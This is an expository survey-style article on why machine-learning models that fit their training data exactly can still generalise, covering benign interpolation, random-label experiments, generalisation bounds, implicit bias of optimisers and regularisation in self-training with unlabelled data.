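# Why models that fit their training data exactly can still generalise, and whether regularisation matters once unlabelled data is added

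## What interpolation, overfitting and regularisation mean

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs agree with a set of examples. The purpose is to predict well on new cases, which is called generalisation. Statisticians long taught that a model should not fit its examples too closely, because real data contain errors and a model that reproduces them has learned something false. However, in experiments from 2016 onwards, large neural networks often matched every training example, including some wrongly labelled ones, and still predicted new cases well. Fitting the examples exactly is called interpolation. Regularisation is anything that restrains the fit. How much of it a model needs is less settled than it once was, both for ordinary training and for models that learn partly from unlabelled examples,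 which come without answers.

### A curve through ten points

Someone measures the height of a sine wave at ten evenly spaced positions over one period, using an instrument that makes small random errors, and wants to predict the height elsewhere from those measurements alone. Each measurement has the form y = f(x) + ε, where x is the position (the input), y is the measured height (the label), f is the true curve, and ε is the label noise, with mean zero and variance σ². When labels are categories, such as the animal in a photograph, label noise means that some photographs are labelled with the wrong animal.

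Polynomials are natural candidates for the fitted curve. A straight line has two adjustable coefficients, a cubic has four, and a degree-9 polynomial has ten. The training error is the average squared gap between the fitted curve and the ten measurements. The test error is the expected squared gap on a fresh measurement at a fresh position. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) point out in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* that training cannot minimise the test error directly, because nobody has the full distribution of new cases. Fresh noise is unpredictable, so the lowest possible test error is σ², which the true curve f achieves.

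The line misses the wave and the cubic follows it fairly well. The degree-9 polynomial passes through all ten measurements, because its ten coefficients are enough to satisfy ten conditions. Those coefficients can reach hundreds of thousands, with alternating signs, so that huge terms cancel at the ten measured positions but not between them. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar degree-9 example, in which the curve has zero training error, fits the noise and generalises badly.

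Now imagine repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh noise. Bias is the gap between the average fitted curve and the true one. Variance is how much the fitted curve moves from one repetition to the next. For squared error the expected test error splits exactly:

test error = σ² + bias² + variance

The line has high bias and low variance, while the degree-9 curve has low bias and high variance. In this bias-variance trade-off, bias falls and variance rises as the model becomes more flexible, so test error follows a U-shaped curve and the modeller should look for its lowest point. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write that classical statistics balances the two by tuning an explicit parameter. In this example the parameter is the degree.

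Training error is a poor guide to where test error is lowest. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (Shalizi, 2024) works through the classical result for fresh labels measured at the same inputs. The error on the fresh labels exceeds the training error by twice the average covariance between each label's noise and the fitted value at that point. This covariance measures how far the fit has followed the noise. For a least-squares fit with k coefficients to n points, the excess is 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance.

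| Degree | Coefficients | Expected training error | Expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8σ² + bias² | 1.2σ² + bias² |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6σ² + bias² | 1.4σ² + bias² |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 2σ² |

Even the cubic has fitted some of the noise. The bottom row holds for every exact fit, whatever its shape, because the curve reproduces the noise in the training labels, a fresh label has new noise, and the two variances add. As Shalizi notes, exact fits can therefore differ only at inputs outside the training set. They differ a great deal there. For the degree-9 curve through ten evenly spaced points, direct calculation puts the variance at about 0.8σ² in the middle of the range and about 38σ² midway between the first two points. Passing through the noisy points adds σ² to the expected squared error at those points, but the large errors come from how the curve behaves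 between points near the ends of the range.

A model that fits its training data exactly can have large errors between the data points even when the data contain no noise. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) samples the smooth function tanh(10x) without noise at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials by least squares. At degree 50, where the fit first becomes exact, the largest error between the points exceeds ten million.

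Examples like these are the reason for the usual advice to stop short of a perfect fit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes Hastie and colleagues, who warn in a standard textbook that zero training error is a sign of overfitting and usually means poor predictions on new cases. Gerbelot and colleagues state the conventional wisdom as a rule never to insist on zero training error.

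"Overfitting" has two meanings. Gerbelot and colleagues define it as fitting the noise, but in everyday use it also implies a bad test error. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) separates the two by plotting models' training error against their test error. Underfitting means both errors are high, and overfitting in the everyday sense means training error is low but test error is high. In what the literature calls benign overfitting, both are low, and it has the name only because training error is well below test error. "Benign interpolation" is a clearer term for the important case, an exact fit to noisy labels with test error close to the best achievable. Ranade and Sahai also construct a linear problem that shows the remaining combination, high training error with low test error. Over a certain range of training-set sizes, any linear combination of the training examples that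 predicts well must fit those examples worse than a model that always predicts zero.

### More parameters than examples

With ten points, degree 9 is the interpolation threshold, the model size at which exact fitting first becomes possible, and there is only one exact fit. At higher degrees there are infinitely many. The product (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x₁₀), where x₁ to x₁₀ are the measured positions, is zero at each of those positions. Adding any nonzero constant multiple of it to the degree-9 curve therefore gives a degree-10 curve that still passes through every measurement but can be quite different in between. At degree 12 the exact fits form a three-dimensional family. Trefethen counts the same way for his 51 samples, where the exact fits at degree n above 50 form a space of dimension n − 50.

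Suppose a linear model has p parameters and n training examples, with p greater than n. The least-squares solution must satisfy p equations whose matrix has rank at most n, so at least p − n directions in parameter space remain free. Dar and colleagues add that all the solutions fit the training data exactly if the labels lie within the range of outputs that the model can produce on those inputs, which they do for generic data. A model is overparameterised if it has enough free parameters to interpolate its training data, usually in many ways, so having many parameters is not sufficient. Dar and colleagues do not count the pretraining of large language models as a standard case, because developers often run through the training text only once or a few times, and the model's loss on that text need not come near zero even though it memorises a good deal of it.

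Many functions can fit the training data exactly, so a learning rule needs some other basis for choosing among them. Gerbelot and colleagues trace this to the "no free lunch" theorem: for any learning rule there is some distribution of data on which the rule does little better than guessing, even though a perfect predictor exists. A rule that works must therefore favour some functions over others, and the favoured ones must suit the problem. Wilson demonstrates this by fitting a polynomial of degree 150 with a heavier penalty on higher-order coefficients, for example γʲ times the square of the j-th coefficient, where γ is greater than 1. The polynomial describes simple data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly. He concludes that the bias-variance "trade-off" is a misnomer, since a flexible model with the right preference can have both low bias and low variance, and that this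 is not specific to deep learning.

The demonstration seems to settle the narrow point that the number of parameters alone does not determine how well a model will predict. But Wilson chose a penalty that suits the curves he fitted. A neural network often has no explicit penalty, and it is harder to say which functions its training favours and why.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation is anything that the modeller adds to training in order to restrain the fit. The common kinds are these:

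- A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so that a large weight has to earn its place by improving the fit. On the degree-9 curve a tiny λ calms the oscillations, and a large one flattens the curve until it misses the wave. Plain gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps of size η, and under this penalty each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ, which is why neural-network practitioners call the method weight decay.
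- Early stopping halts training when the error on a held-out set of examples stops falling, before the model has had time to fit the noise. Some writers class it as implicit, since it adds no term to the loss.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot come to depend on any one of them.
- Augmentation trains on altered copies of the inputs whose labels should stay the same. For small colour photographs, Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, pad each image by two pixels on every side, crop a random window of the original size, and flip the result left to right half of the time.

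Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the optimiser, the starting point and the architecture, with no added penalty. The clearest example is a linear model trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Dar and colleagues note that if all the weights start at zero, gradient descent arrives at the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean length, although the loss has no term for length. The ridge regression solution also approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as the penalty strength λ shrinks towards zero.

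In these terms, the first question is when a model that interpolates noisy labels with little or no explicit regularisation has test error close to the best achievable, and what leads training to such a solution.

### Examples without labels

A labelled example is an input with its answer, and an unlabelled example is an input alone. Unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect, but labels are often hard to get. Verma and colleagues mention documents in extinct languages, which only a few scholars can annotate. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones.

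Unlabelled inputs can help if their distribution is related to their labels. The usual assumption is that inputs form clusters and that members of a cluster tend to share a class. The boundary between classes should then run through regions where inputs are sparse, and unlabelled inputs help locate those regions. Consistency regularisation uses this by penalising a model if its prediction changes after a small change to an unlabelled input.

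Another method has the model supply the missing answers. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled example and that then serves as a training target. Self-training is training a model on its own pseudo-labels, once or repeatedly. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, write the typical objective for two classes, +1 and −1, as a sum of two parts:

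total loss = average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over labelled examples + λ × average of ℓ(ŷ, f(x)) over unlabelled examples

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, and λ is the weight of the unlabelled part, not a ridge penalty. The pseudo-label ŷ is +1 if f(x) is zero or positive and −1 otherwise. An unlabelled example contributes only if the size of f(x) reaches a threshold Γ, so the model uses only its confident pseudo-labels. In the iterative version, the model labels the examples that pass the threshold, trains on them, and repeats both steps with the improved model.

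In the title of the paper by Verma and colleagues, "interpolation" means blending two inputs, not fitting the training labels exactly. Their method mixes two unlabelled images, say 30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other, and trains the model so that its prediction for the blend is the same mix of its predictions for the two images. This is a form of consistency regularisation.

Oymak and Gulcu observe that supervised models often do well at zero training loss, but that fitting wrong pseudo-labels is a natural worry. They then ask, "How crucial is regularization when it comes to learning with unlabeled data?" In their analysis of linear classifiers, they found cases where self-training fails without regularisation.

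Results from the supervised case do not settle this, because the targets in the unlabelled part of the loss depend on f. In supervised training each y comes from outside the model, so zero training error at least means that the model fits some evidence, whereas ŷ in the unlabelled part is the model's own prediction. With squared loss, any function that outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every unlabelled input makes that part zero, whether or not the outputs are right. A thousand unlabelled images have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and a sufficiently overparameterised model can achieve zero loss with each of them while also fitting all the labelled examples. The unlabelled part is also zero if the function's outputs on the unlabelled inputs all stay below the threshold, since no example then counts. Which solution is reached depends on the model that self-training starts from and on whatever regularisation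 acts during self-training.

Pseudo-labels also contain a different kind of error. Standard theory, including the model Dar and colleagues set out, assumes that label noise is independent of the input, so errors on neighbouring examples tend to cancel. Errors in pseudo-labels depend on the input, because they come from the model's own weaknesses. A classifier that mistakes ginger cats for foxes will label most of them as foxes, and averaging over more ginger cats does not help. A proof that interpolating independent noise does no harm therefore does not apply to pseudo-labels.

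Unlabelled data might also reduce the need for explicit regularisation, because the unlabelled part of the loss can itself constrain the fit. Verma and colleagues show in a theoretical analysis that their blending term acts as a regulariser adapted to the data, and reduces overfitting to the labelled points when the model's predictions are confident. Targets can also come from a second model or from the data, rather than from the model being trained. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. In both cases the target stays fixed while the model changes.

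## 2016: Deep networks fit random labels and still predict well

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much a neural network can memorise. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and airplanes. They then trained standard networks on these images with the settings they had used for the true labels. The new labels were unrelated to the photographs, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

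The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. All five networks tested reached at least 99.34% training accuracy. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise, and the error began to fall sooner than it did with random labels on real photographs, possibly because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without retuning.

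The networks have enough parameters to fit random labels in principle. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs with d coordinates each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and places one hinge-shaped unit just before each input. Each unit can then correct the output at the next input without changing the outputs at earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the networks used in the experiment. It was surprising that ordinary training found weights that fit random labels so easily.

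In other runs, Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with that fraction until it reached chance level. The networks had evidently learned from the correct labels while memorising the random ones. However, the researchers did not compare the test error with the lowest achievable error at each noise level, so these runs do not establish that the interpolation was benign.

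### Switching regularisation off

The same researchers trained networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels with and without two explicit regularisers, weight decay and augmentation by random cropping. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case. These are the test accuracies, in per cent.

| Network | Both | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
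| Small Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet (an older convolutional design) | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Cropping raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and weight decay changed it by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. The choice of network mattered far more, and Inception scored over 30 points higher than the fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

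"Not necessary" here means only that a network can predict far better than chance without explicit regularisation. Regularisation can still make a large difference, as it did on ImageNet. Inception had a test accuracy of 77.84% with augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none of them. The run without regularisers came closest to an exact fit, with 99.53% training accuracy against 92.18% for the fully regularised run, but it had the lowest test accuracy of the four runs the researchers report.

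The claim that regularisation is "not sufficient" is based on the random-label runs. With weight decay on, Inception and the fully connected networks still memorised random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet did not, so weight decay did limit memorisation in at least one case.

The CIFAR-10 table also supports narrower conclusions than its reputation suggests. It uses the original labels with no added noise, so it does not measure how much regularisation helps when many labels are wrong. It reports one accuracy per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of 0.3 points may be due to chance. The networks in the "neither" column still had implicit regularisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs within a small batch of examples, is not designed as a regulariser, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

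### Why uniform convergence bounds fail

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that the gap between training error and test error is unlikely to exceed a certain size. This guarantee is easy to give for a single model chosen before seeing the data, because the training examples are then a random sample of the cases the model will face, and with enough of them the training error will be close to the true error. But training picks a model after seeing the data, and may pick one whose training error is low by luck.

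Uniform convergence deals with this by asking for the poll to be accurate for every model in the class at once. The more models there are, the more chances one of them has to look good by luck, so the guarantee weakens as the class grows. For a class of N models and n examples, a standard argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every model's gap is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With 50,000 examples, δ = 5% and a million models, the formula gives 1.3 percentage points. A model class that can assign ten labels to 50,000 images in every possible way contains at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ models, for which the formula gives 107 points. This bound is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 100 points.

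Neural networks form an infinite class, so theorists replace N with a measure of capacity. Rademacher complexity, for instance, is how closely the best-fitting model in the class can match random labels, on average. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this directly, and its value was near the maximum.

The same training procedure also reached the random-label solutions, so it is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of the class. For small Inception without regularisers, the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. A bound that depends only on the network and the training procedure must hold in both cases, so it must be at least about 90 points. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which bounds the gap by the most that replacing one training example can change the loss. This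 measure also doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random.

Label noise creates a separate difficulty for bounds on the gap between training and test error. Suppose 10% is the lowest test error any classifier can achieve, because that share of labels is unpredictable. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many training examples there are. No bound that shrinks towards zero as examples are added can hold for this model, even though its test error may be 10.5%, close to the lowest achievable.

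Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the argument for any noise level q and conclude that the bounds are vacuous, which goes slightly too far. A bound of 12 points would be very informative here, because it would guarantee a test error of at most 12%. But such a bound would have to be almost exact, and theorists usually design bounds to shrink at a good rate, with loose constants.

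### Earlier doubts, and kernel machines

Researchers had noticed parts of this before. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the gap in understanding to work by Bartlett in 1996 and credits Zhang and colleagues with making it clearer. The statistician Leo Breiman had remarked on the gap in 1995. Schapire and colleagues reported in 1998 that the test error of AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, could keep falling after training error reached zero. They explained this by margins, which measure how decisively the combined classifier gets each training example right. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks of increasing size and found that test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to reach zero training error. They suggested that training implicitly controls the size of the weights,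 so the number of units does not measure the capacity that matters.

*To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) showed that depth has little to do with whether a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and each training input. With the Gaussian kernel, similarity falls off as exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. Solving one linear system gives weights that fit every label exactly. On six real datasets, these exact fits had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error of the kernel solutions compared, and early stopping helped little or not at all.

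The researchers also tested noisy labels, which the CIFAR-10 table does not cover. In one synthetic problem with overlapping classes, the best possible error was 15.9%. The interpolating kernel machine's accuracy stayed within 5% of the best possible, even after they added more noise. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the machine's error stayed close to the lowest achievable as they corrupted more labels, and with 80% corruption the machine still did well above chance. These results are much better evidence for benign interpolation than the partly randomised runs of 2016.

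Kernel theory did not explain these results either. Its bounds usually grow with the norm of the fitted function, a measure of how large and rough it is. Belkin and colleagues proved that with noisy labels and a Gaussian kernel, the norm must exceed A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), where A and B are positive constants, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input coordinates. This minimum grows faster with n than the correction for sample size in most bounds. For 784-pixel digits, n^(1/d) hardly changes at realistic sample sizes, so the theorem alone implies little, but the measured norms are also evidence against the bounds. In a synthetic problem with well-separated classes, 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the classifier still performed at the best achievable level.

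On MNIST, a Gaussian kernel needed 873 passes through the data to fit random labels, compared with 20 to fit the true labels. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak at each training point, needed 7 passes for random labels and 4 for the true ones. The two kernels had very similar test errors, with and without added noise, so how easily a method memorises noise seems to be a poor guide to how well it predicts.

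Belkin and colleagues concluded that theorists should understand kernels first. That is a reasonable research strategy, but kernels and deep networks may predict well for different reasons. In *Fit without fear* (2021), Belkin wrote that it was still unclear whether kernel learning could conclusively explain generalisation in neural networks.

### Bounds that get worse with more data

After 2016, many theorists tried to make uniform convergence work by applying it only to the networks that training reaches on realistic data, for example those whose weights stay near their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how two such bounds changed as the training set grew. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly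 by a fixed margin. With m training examples, test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^(0.68). At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error by about 70% and makes the bound more than six times larger. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

They then asked whether a cleverer bound could succeed, and constructed a case where none can. Each input has a few signal coordinates that determine its class and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than m. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step. The quantity to follow is its score for the correct class, which must be positive for a correct answer:

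- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D), which is about 1 when D = 1000m. The classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, the signal again contributes 4, but the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets every such input wrong.

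The reversed training set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must ignore the same datasets for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. Some classifier therefore still gets every example wrong on a typical-looking dataset, although its test error is almost zero. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the tightest possible uniform bound is then nearly vacuous, even if it covers only classifiers with tiny test error. They found the same pattern in a two-layer network trained to separate points on two concentric spheres.

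These examples contain no label noise, so the failure is distinct from the 10-point gap above. They show that uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied only to the models that training reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that photographs behave like the constructed data, and their proof does not rule out that uniform convergence works for training with weight decay. They suggested stability as an alternative. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, argues that one version of stability can explain generalisation in some interpolating models but not in others.

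### Whether older theory already had the answer

The experiments undermine the use of classical theorems to explain why networks predict well, but they don't contradict the theorems themselves. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems give a guarantee for every possible distribution of data only if the class of models has limited capacity. Large networks don't meet that condition, but a model without the guarantee can still predict well on particular data.

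Wilson goes further and argues that a different part of the old theory does explain it. In his main bound, the analyst gives every possible model h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A huge class of models does not by itself weaken the generalisation bound, because the bound depends on the weight given to the chosen model and not on the number of models in the class. One way to set the weights is to give a model that compresses to C bits a weight of about 2^(−C). PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models.

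With 50,000 examples and δ = 5% again, a network that fits every label and compresses to 1,000 bytes has a test error of at most about 24%. Random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them needs a file at least that large on average. At that size the bound is 107%, the same useless figure as before. The formula therefore distinguishes the compressible network from the one that fits random labels, which capacity measures cannot do.

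In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) proposed a test: a good measure of generalisation must differ between real and randomised labels. Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes bounds pass this test. He cites Dziugaite and Roy (2017), whose bounds were informative for structured MNIST data but vacuous for a noisy version. He also cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who showed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%. This seems a fair answer to the 2016 claim that nobody had a precise measure by which such networks are simple.

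This answer is weaker for noisy labels. Suppose 10% of the 50,000 labels are wrong at random. A network that fits them all must store which labels are wrong and what each wrong label is, which takes about 39,000 bits even if nothing else needs storing. The bound above then cannot fall below about 52% on average, although the network's real error might be close to 10%. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of the kernel machine, reproduces the partly randomised experiment with zero training error, and that a quantity tied to PAC-Bayes bounds worsens as more labels are randomised. That change is in the right direction, but it does not establish that fitting the noise exactly is nearly harmless.

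If compression changes a network's predictions, a bound based on the compressed file applies to the compressed network rather than the original. Nagarajan and Kolter noted in 2019 that the informative bounds then available held only for networks that had been compressed, randomised or otherwise modified. They showed that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous for the original classifiers in their examples.

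Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the explanation itself. Classical theory explains good generalisation by the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts explain it by the simplicity of a single model, which depends on the language used to describe that model. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet varying it can fit any labelling of any number of suitably chosen points. A compression bound is tight only if the data suit the chosen encoding, so calling the result Occam's razor leaves an assumption about the data unstated.

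The bound still holds as a guarantee despite this objection. Someone who fixes any encoding in advance and then obtains a small file with low training error has good evidence that the model will generalise. But the bound is not a full explanation, because we still need to explain why the file is small. Wilson answers that real-world data and trained networks both tend to have short descriptions, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. He calls the reason it is stronger in larger networks an open question.

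## From 2017: Which of the many interpolating solutions training finds

The optimiser may partly explain why training produces simple networks, because it moves the weights along a particular path to a particular exact fit. For a linear model trained on squared loss from zero weights, a short proof shows why that fit is the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Gradient descent on a linear model

Suppose a model predicts w·x, the sum of the input coordinates multiplied by their weights. It has more weights than training examples, no training input is a weighted sum of the others, and all the weights start at zero. The lecture notes by Boyer (2022), *Living la vida loca*, contain a proof that runs as follows:

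1. For half the squared error on example i, the gradient is (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is a number times the input. Each update therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to w, and w never leaves their span, the set of all weighted sums of those inputs.
2. Only one exact fit lies in the span. If there were two, their difference would give zero on every training input, so it would be at right angles to all of them. But the difference also lies in the span, and the only vector with both properties is zero.
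3. Every other exact fit equals this one plus some vector c at right angles to the span. By Pythagoras, its squared length is larger by |c|². The fit in the span is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it.

If the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, a linear model fits it exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining error at each step. The weights approach (1, 2), which has squared length 5. The weights (5, 0) also fit, but their squared length is 25. If training starts at (2, 0) instead, the updates still point along (1, 2), and the weights converge to (2.6, 1.2), the exact fit nearest to the starting point.

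Boyer shows that the result also holds for momentum and for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a few examples. SGD converges here even with a fixed step size, because every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit. Whether the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well depends on the data.

### Other optimisers and other norms

The proof does not cover Adam and Adagrad, two popular optimisers, because they rescale the update to each weight separately, which can move w out of the span. In the one-example problem, the choice of method affects the prediction for a new input, (1, 0), even though all four results below fit the training example.

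| Method | Final weights | What is smallest | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Sum of squares | 1 |
| Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute values | 0 |
| Adam, without its small stabilising constant | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on u₁ and u₂, where each weight is w = u² | (0.05, 2.48) | Nearly the sum of absolute values | 0.05 |

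The last row uses the same optimiser as the first, with very small steps, but a different parametrisation of the model. Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so the weight with the larger input coordinate becomes much larger than the other. Both weights start at 0.001 here. If they start at 1, training ends near (1.35, 1.82), so the solution it finds depends on the starting scale as well as the parametrisation.

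With more training examples and squared loss, coordinate descent and Adam need not minimise these norms. There is a general result for mirror descent, which replaces ordinary distance with another measure chosen in advance. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* that mirror descent started from zero can reach the exact fit with the smallest ℓq norm, for any q above 1. The ℓq norm is the q-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|^q.

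When labels are noisy, the norm that best matches the true weights is not always the best choice. Adamczak and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this for data in which only one true weight is nonzero. With N examples and N² weights, the squared error of the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) shrinks only as 1/log N, even though this norm favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Using an ℓq norm with q slightly above 1 brings the rate close to 1/N. The ℓ1 solution finds the true weight but is worse at absorbing the noise.

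### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is the score for the correct class and y is +1 or −1. This loss is positive for every finite score. If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then grow without limit while their direction settles down. After t steps,

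w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary through the origin that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

This happens because each example affects the weight updates with a strength of about e^(−m), where m is its score. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the effect of one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, the scores spread further apart, until only the examples nearest the boundary noticeably affect the updates. The weights become a sum of positive multiples of those examples, which is the condition for a maximum margin.

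Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why predictions can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. The loss on held-out examples may rise meanwhile, because larger weights increase the loss on every remaining mistake. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, improved the rate to log t/√t by using steps that grow as the gradient shrinks. They also showed that the maximum-margin result does not hold for losses that decrease too slowly at high scores.

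The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this result to explain generalisation, since standard bounds guarantee a low test error when the margin is large. However, the theorem also applies to random labels, which a linear model with more weights than examples can usually separate. Gradient descent then finds the separator with the largest possible margin for those labels, but that margin may still be very small.

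Explicit regularisation can preserve this preference or replace it. Soudry and colleagues note that a ridge penalty gives the same direction as its strength shrinks to zero. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, gives each score a finite target, so the weights stop growing and the scores cluster around that target. For Gaussian data the weights then point along Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that maximises the separation between class averages relative to the spread within each class. In their simulations the direction changed abruptly when they switched this regularisation on, then varied little with its strength.

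### From linear models to networks

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is homogeneous if it has no bias terms. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the maximum-margin problem.

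This is weaker than the linear result. Every maximum-margin solution meets those conditions, but so can other points, including ones with a smaller margin. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach zero error. Bias terms in later layers and ordinary skip connections break homogeneity, so the theorem doesn't cover most modern networks.

Golbari and colleagues nevertheless found traces of the predicted structure in such networks. Under the theorem, the final weights are a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples closest to the boundary. They took a trained network and a pool of candidate images, and looked for the combination of the images' gradients that best reproduced the network's weights. Images with large coefficients were usually training images. When the researchers knew only the weights and the pool, this method identified training images better than rival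 methods did. This is decent evidence that the theory describes something real, but it does not measure how close those networks were to a maximum margin.

### Large steps and noisy labels

In a network, the size and randomness of the gradient steps can also affect which solution training finds. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, the weights move away from the minimum, so large steps rule out sharply curved minima. A linear model with squared loss has the same curvature at every exact fit, so this effect does not favour one fit over another.

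Flatter minima are often associated with better predictions, but the link is unreliable. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that explanations based on flatness can fail when training data are scarce.

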